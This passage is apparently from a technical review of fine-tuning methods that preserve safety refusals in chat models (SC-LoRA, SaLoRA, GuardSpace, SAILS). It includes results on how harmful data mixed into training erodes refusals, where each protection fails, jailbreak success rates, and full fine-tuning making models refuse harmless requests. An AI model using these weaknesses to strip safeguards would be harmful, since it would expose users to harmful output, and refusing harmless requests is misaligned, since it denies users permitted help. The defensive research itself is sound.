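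Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated outputs whose average squares are 4 and 1 on the new task, and 6 and 0.5 on the safety data. With β = 0, the scores are 4 and 1, so a rank-one adapter is assigned the first output. With β = 0.5, the scores are −1 and 0.25, so it is assigned the second. In practice, Luo and colleagues sum each example's outputs over all its tokens before computing the covariance, so a direction can look unused if the tokens' outputs cancel along it.

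Luo and colleagues describe this start as a constraint on the adapter's output, but B can leave S as soon as training begins. Some protection remains in the first weight change, −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG). If the layer's output for a harmful request has no component in S, then A gives zero on that request, and the term GAᵀA does not change the output. The term BBᵀG can still change it, but only along directions in S. Later steps change both A and B, and the protection weakens.

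The frozen-A example from the previous section can show by how much. Let W be the identity, so that outputs equal inputs. The protected input is (1, 0), the training input is (1, 1), and SC-LoRA has chosen the output direction (0, 1). The adapter starts with A = (0, 1) and B as the column (0, 1). If training raises the first output for (1, 1) by 1 and ignores the second, the first output for the protected input rises by 0.15, compared with 0.50 under full fine-tuning. However, the protected input's second output, which full fine-tuning leaves unchanged, rises by 0.21.

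### SC-LoRA with harmless and partly harmful data

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on SamSum, a set of 14,732 harmless dialogue summaries. They asked each model the 330 harmful questions that Qi and colleagues released. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that received a 5. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. All adapters have rank 128.

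| Method | Harmful-answer rate | Approximate number of answers | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.2% | 4 | 24.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.5% | 18 | 51.4 |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 8 | 50.3 |
| PiSSA | 4.2% | 14 | 51.9 |
| CorDA, protecting refusals | 0.6% | 2 | 50.9 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 6 | 52.5 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 0% | 0 | 51.7 |

The ranking is weak evidence for SC-LoRA because LoRA added only about four harmful answers to the original four, leaving little damage to prevent. Each row also comes from a single seed. A model that gives worst-rated answers nearly 1% of the time could still give none on 330 questions by chance, so we can learn almost nothing from the two-answer gap between SC-LoRA and CorDA.

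A second experiment did more damage to safety behavior. Luo and colleagues took 25,600 mathematics examples and replaced 1% of them with harmful questions and answers. They tried three learning rates for LoRA and used 0.00002 for every other method.

| Method | Harmful-answer rate | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00002 | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00005 | 23.6% | 37.7% |
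| LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| PiSSA | 29.4% | 41.8% |
| CorDA, learning mode | 67.3% | 43.8% |
| CorDA, protecting refusals | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 1.2% | 45.3% |

The starting values made a large difference here. CorDA's two modes used the same learning rate and had no lasting constraint, but their harmful-answer rates were 67.3% and 1.2%. Slower learning can't fully explain gaps like this, because SC-LoRA at β = 0.9 learned more mathematics than CorDA's learning mode and gave far fewer harmful answers.

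This result still comes from one seed and one pass over the data, and the harmful training examples came from the same researchers as the test questions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their starting point does not strongly constrain later updates, and they expect it to preserve less after longer or more complex training. They give the example of a test of stored knowledge, in which accuracy on NQ Open fell from 18.9% to 10.6% even though the protected data came from NQ Open.

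### SaLoRA's safety module

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, protect output directions with a fixed matrix M, which they call the safety module. They run the model on about 300 harmful requests with safe answers and find the layer's strongest output directions, the columns of a matrix U. The number of columns is the safety rank, which is 32 in their main experiments. The module is M = I − UUᵀ, and the layer computes

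(W − MB₀A₀)x + MBAx,

where A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting values.

M removes everything the adapter would write along U, so the layer's output in those directions stays equal to Wx throughout training. This holds for any given input x, harmful or not. As with Null-LoRA, the other directions can still change, so later layers can receive something new along with the original safety signal.

The module also stops the new task from using the protected directions, which makes learning harder. Li and colleagues choose the adapter's starting values to compensate for this, using data from the new task only. They first find the layer's strongest output directions T on that data. Setting B = T and A = TᵀW would give almost the same start as SC-LoRA with β = 0. Those two matrices differ in size, so Li and colleagues use PiSSA's factors instead and multiply B by TTᵀ, which keeps only the part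 of B that writes along T. (Their summary of the training procedure refers back to the simpler version.)

They fine-tuned four chat models for one pass on the harmless Alpaca data. They then gave the models the harmful requests in the 30% of AdvBench that they had not used to build the module, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The table shows the share of answers it labeled unsafe with rank-16 adapters.

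| Model | Before | LoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 31.7% |

This is better evidence about harmless data than the SamSum experiment, because ordinary LoRA did much more damage. The protection also extended to JailbreakBench, a separate set of requests. The rate there was 37% for LoRA and between 1% and 5% for versions of SaLoRA. The Mistral model ended up safer than it began, so SaLoRA did more than preserve its existing behavior. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, which left the safety features relatively stronger.

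Llama-2-7B-Chat was both more accurate and safer with SaLoRA than with LoRA at rank 16. It averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA on eight tests of common sense, and its harmful-answer rate was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA.

Li and colleagues did not measure the start's effect on safety without the module. When they replaced their start with LoRA's, they reported only accuracy on the common-sense tests, which was lower than ordinary LoRA's. An experiment with different ranks gives some indirect evidence, since safety varied with the size of the module but not with that of the start. With the module at a safety rank of 16, the harmful-answer rate on AdvBench was 4% whether the start used 16, 32 or 64 task directions. Raising the safety rank to 64 lowered the rate to 1%.

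The PiSSA results also suggest that SaLoRA's module provides most of the protection. PiSSA starts with the same A as SaLoRA but has no module, and all four models gave more harmful answers after training with PiSSA than with LoRA. The comparison is imperfect because PiSSA and SaLoRA start with different values of B.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, could not reproduce SaLoRA's success. In their experiments, most of which mixed harmful examples into the training data, SaLoRA did worse than every other defense they tried, and they left it out of their comparisons.

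### GuardSpace's start and projector

Zhang and colleagues' own method, GuardSpace, sets the adapter's starting values with CorDA's knowledge-preserving recipe, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench as the protected data. The adapter therefore starts from the 128 components that contribute least to the layer's output on those requests.

GuardSpace also places a projector between the layer's input and the adapter. Zhang and colleagues record the layer's inputs X on another collection of 520 harmful requests, compute C = XXᵀ, and take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. With these as the columns of a matrix N, the projector is P = NNᵀ. It keeps only the input directions that none of the sampled requests use. The frozen weight is W′ = W − B₀A₀P, and the layer computes (W′ + BAP)x. For any sampled input, Px = 0, so

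(W′ + BAP)x = W′x = Wx,

whatever values A and B have reached.

SaLoRA's module preserves a few output directions for all inputs, while this projector preserves the whole output, but only for sampled inputs. For other inputs, the adapter can still change the output in any direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the starting point and the projector separately by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K. A moderation model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests that were not in the training data.

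| Adapter's start | Projector | Harmful-answer rate | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary LoRA) | no | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Components least relevant to safety | no | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Components least relevant to safety | yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provided nearly all the protection. The start alone lowered the harmful-answer rate by only four percentage points, although it improved accuracy. All four rates are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with a test of 250 requests. If so, adding the start to the projector prevented four harmful answers.

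The comparison between LoRA and GuardSpace's start alone may not be entirely fair, because the LoRA baseline has rank 8 while GuardSpace's adapters have rank 128. A larger adapter can more easily learn both mathematics and harmful answers, so the start may have prevented more damage than the table suggests. Testing an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 128 would show whether it did.

The training data in this experiment probably included harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues mix 10% harmful examples into their data by default, and LoRA's 56.0% matches its result at that setting in another of their experiments. With entirely harmless mathematics data, the rate was 8.8% for LoRA and 2.8% for GuardSpace, compared with 2.4% before fine-tuning. They did not test the parts separately on that data, so the starting values could matter more or less when the data is harmless.

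### Why the same start succeeds in one test and fails in another

With CorDA's start, the harmful-answer rate was 1.2% in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but it was 52.0% with essentially the same start in Zhang and colleagues'. The amount of training could explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues trained their models on 25,600 examples, including 256 harmful ones that each appeared once. Zhang and colleagues' standard schedule makes ten passes over 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and takes many more training steps. The two groups also used different judges and test questions.

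Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They tracked how often harmful requests succeeded during training, with and without the projector. The success rate stayed near its lowest level through eight passes when they used the projector. Without it, refusals held for about six passes and then weakened, and the success rate rose above 20%. The plot doesn't include ordinary LoRA, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the adapter's starting point.

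Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the components in the adapter are irrelevant to safety by deleting up to 1,024 of them from each layer without any training. The success rate of AdvBench requests stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. But when they started GuardSpace's adapter from 1,024 components instead of 128, its harmful-answer rate rose sharply. They conclude that a set this large begins to include components that safety depends on. Their deletion test has the same limitation as CorDA's, because training changes these components instead of deleting them.

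*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) presents WSR-LoRA, which uses PiSSA's start so that the adapter contains part of the aligned weights. This part need not be specific to safety. The method then estimates which adapter entries matter most to safety and keeps them fixed throughout training, rather than relying on the start to provide safety.

### Whether a fixed null space becomes outdated

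One objection to a projector like GuardSpace's is that training changes the activations the developer used to compute it. If an early layer changes, the same harmful request produces different inputs to a later layer, which may no longer lie in the directions the projector blocks.

The equation above rules out this objection for the sampled requests. The projector prevents the changes that would make the null space outdated, by the same layer-by-layer reasoning as for LoRA-Null-v2. If an adapter starts in the null space but has no projector, the curvature of the loss can turn later updates toward the directions that refusals depend on, even if the first gradient avoids them.

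The guarantee is weaker for requests outside the sample. Suppose the sampled input is (1, 0) and a new harmful request produces (1, 0.1). The projector lets the adapter use the second number, so if the adapter multiplies it by 5, the output changes by 0.5. This alters the next layer's input, and the error can grow from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues expect the null space to generalize if the sample covers enough kinds of harmful request. In their tests, the harmful-answer rate was 24.8% with a projector built from 120 requests and between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

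The guarantee may not cover a whole answer, even for a sampled request. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling activations from the requests, not from the refusals. The first token of the answer depends only on the request, so the projector preserves its probabilities. Each later token also depends on the answer so far, and the adapter can change the activations at those answer tokens. Li and colleagues include the safe answers when they build SaLoRA's module, which at least accounts for answer tokens.

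An exact null space may not exist because, as with LoRA-Null, the sampled requests probably produce more activation vectors than a layer has inputs. A practical projector would therefore have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. GuardSpace's starting point, by contrast, requires C to be invertible, so C can't have any zero eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding a small amount to the diagonal of C when they compute the starting point.

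### Do refusals have directions of their own?

These methods all assume that a model can learn a new task without using the directions that its refusals depend on. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives reasons to doubt that safety has directions of its own. Its first experiment finds the main directions of the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base model. It then fully fine-tunes the aligned model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers. If the main directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one.

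The table shows results with only a quarter of the possible directions of each update kept. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The mathematics column comes from the model trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness column from the model trained on harmful answers.

| Model | Part of the update kept | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 47% | 1.55 |
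| Qwen2.5-1.5B | random directions | 50% | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | main alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | all | 61% | 2.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 20% | 1.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | random directions | 23% | 1.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | main alignment directions | 24% | 2.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | all | 30% | 3.41 |

On Qwen, the alignment directions kept 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions kept about 20% of each. The paper concludes that the alignment directions strongly affect behavior in general and are not specific to safety. The Llama-2 results fit this conclusion less well. On that model, the alignment directions kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness and random directions only 10%, but for mathematics the shares were 40% and 30%. Safety may therefore be somewhat concentrated in Llama-2's alignment directions, even if other abilities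 also use them.

A second experiment measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update. There was no separate safety subspace in activations either, because the activations for harmful prompts from two collections were not always more similar to each other than to those for mathematics problems.

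The paper names SaLoRA among the methods that rely on an unsupported assumption. Li and colleagues themselves assume some overlap when they argue that LoRA damages refusals because harmless prompts activate the weights that safety depends on. But the fixed matrices can work without a distinct safety subspace. The directions GuardSpace blocks can serve other purposes too, provided the remaining directions are enough for the new task, as they were for GSM8K. A task whose inputs closely resemble harmful requests, such as classifying them, could be much harder to learn.

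### Whether the way safety was installed matters

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the overlap findings. They trained chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, using full fine-tuning for some models and LoRA for others. For each layer, they compared the eight main input directions of the weight change with those of the original weights and took the largest similarity between any pair, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. In the layers with the highest values, this similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

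LoRA also preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks but reduced MMLU accuracy to 9.3%. Mou and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests too.

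The two papers measure different things, so both can be right. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, whereas *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* compares updates with one another. An update can be almost orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights and still overlap with what a later task will change. Mou and colleagues also compare each layer's input directions, while the other paper's overlap measure uses output directions.

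The way safety was installed could still explain part of the disagreement. Mou and colleagues used the same refusals for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so their comparison is good evidence that the two methods place safety differently. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* did not install safety with LoRA, but it found the same overlap with another training objective, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. If installation matters, LoRA's restriction on the weights is therefore a more likely cause than the training objective.

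Some of the low similarity may come from LoRA's random start and have nothing to do with safety. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the largest similarity between eight random directions and eight fixed ones is typically about 0.04. An adapter whose A stayed close to its random starting values would therefore look almost orthogonal to the original weights, whatever it had learned. The random start can't explain all of the low similarity, though, because LoRA adapters trained on finance and code had higher similarities than the safety adapter.

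It is also uncertain whether orthogonal safety updates last longer. In their main experiments, Mou and colleagues add further rounds of safety training, but they don't fine-tune the resulting models on harmless tasks and retest their refusals. Later fine-tuning can disturb an orthogonal update if the new training inputs activate the same directions. To test this, one could train the same refusals into one model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, match their harmful-answer rates, and then train both on Alpaca.

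### Starting in safety directions to install refusals

A developer who is still training a model to be safe can start the adapter in safety directions instead of away from them. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SAILS. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept.

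SAILS selects the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations. SAILS reduces these directions to a small perpendicular set and starts the adapter's matrix B at 0.1 times that set, so the adapter initially writes in directions associated with safety. SAILS achieved its best safety rate, 99.6%, on Gemma-2-9B. This was 7.4 points higher than full fine-tuning, although SAILS trained only 0.19% of the parameters.

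Wang and colleagues also prove that a sparse autoencoder can recover a safety subspace more accurately than the original activations can, assuming the autoencoder separates concepts well. In the proof, they compare SAILS with a very simple alternative, the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe answers. That difference is a single direction, so it always misses r − 1 dimensions of an r-dimensional subspace. A method that extracted several directions from the original activations might do much better.

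SAILS can add a penalty that pushes activations toward the safety subspace throughout training, so the effect of the starting values can be isolated only in its initialization-only mode. Its main measures are refusals and resistance to attacks immediately after safety training. Even if this starting point makes refusal easier to learn, the refusals may not last longer when another developer fine-tunes the model.
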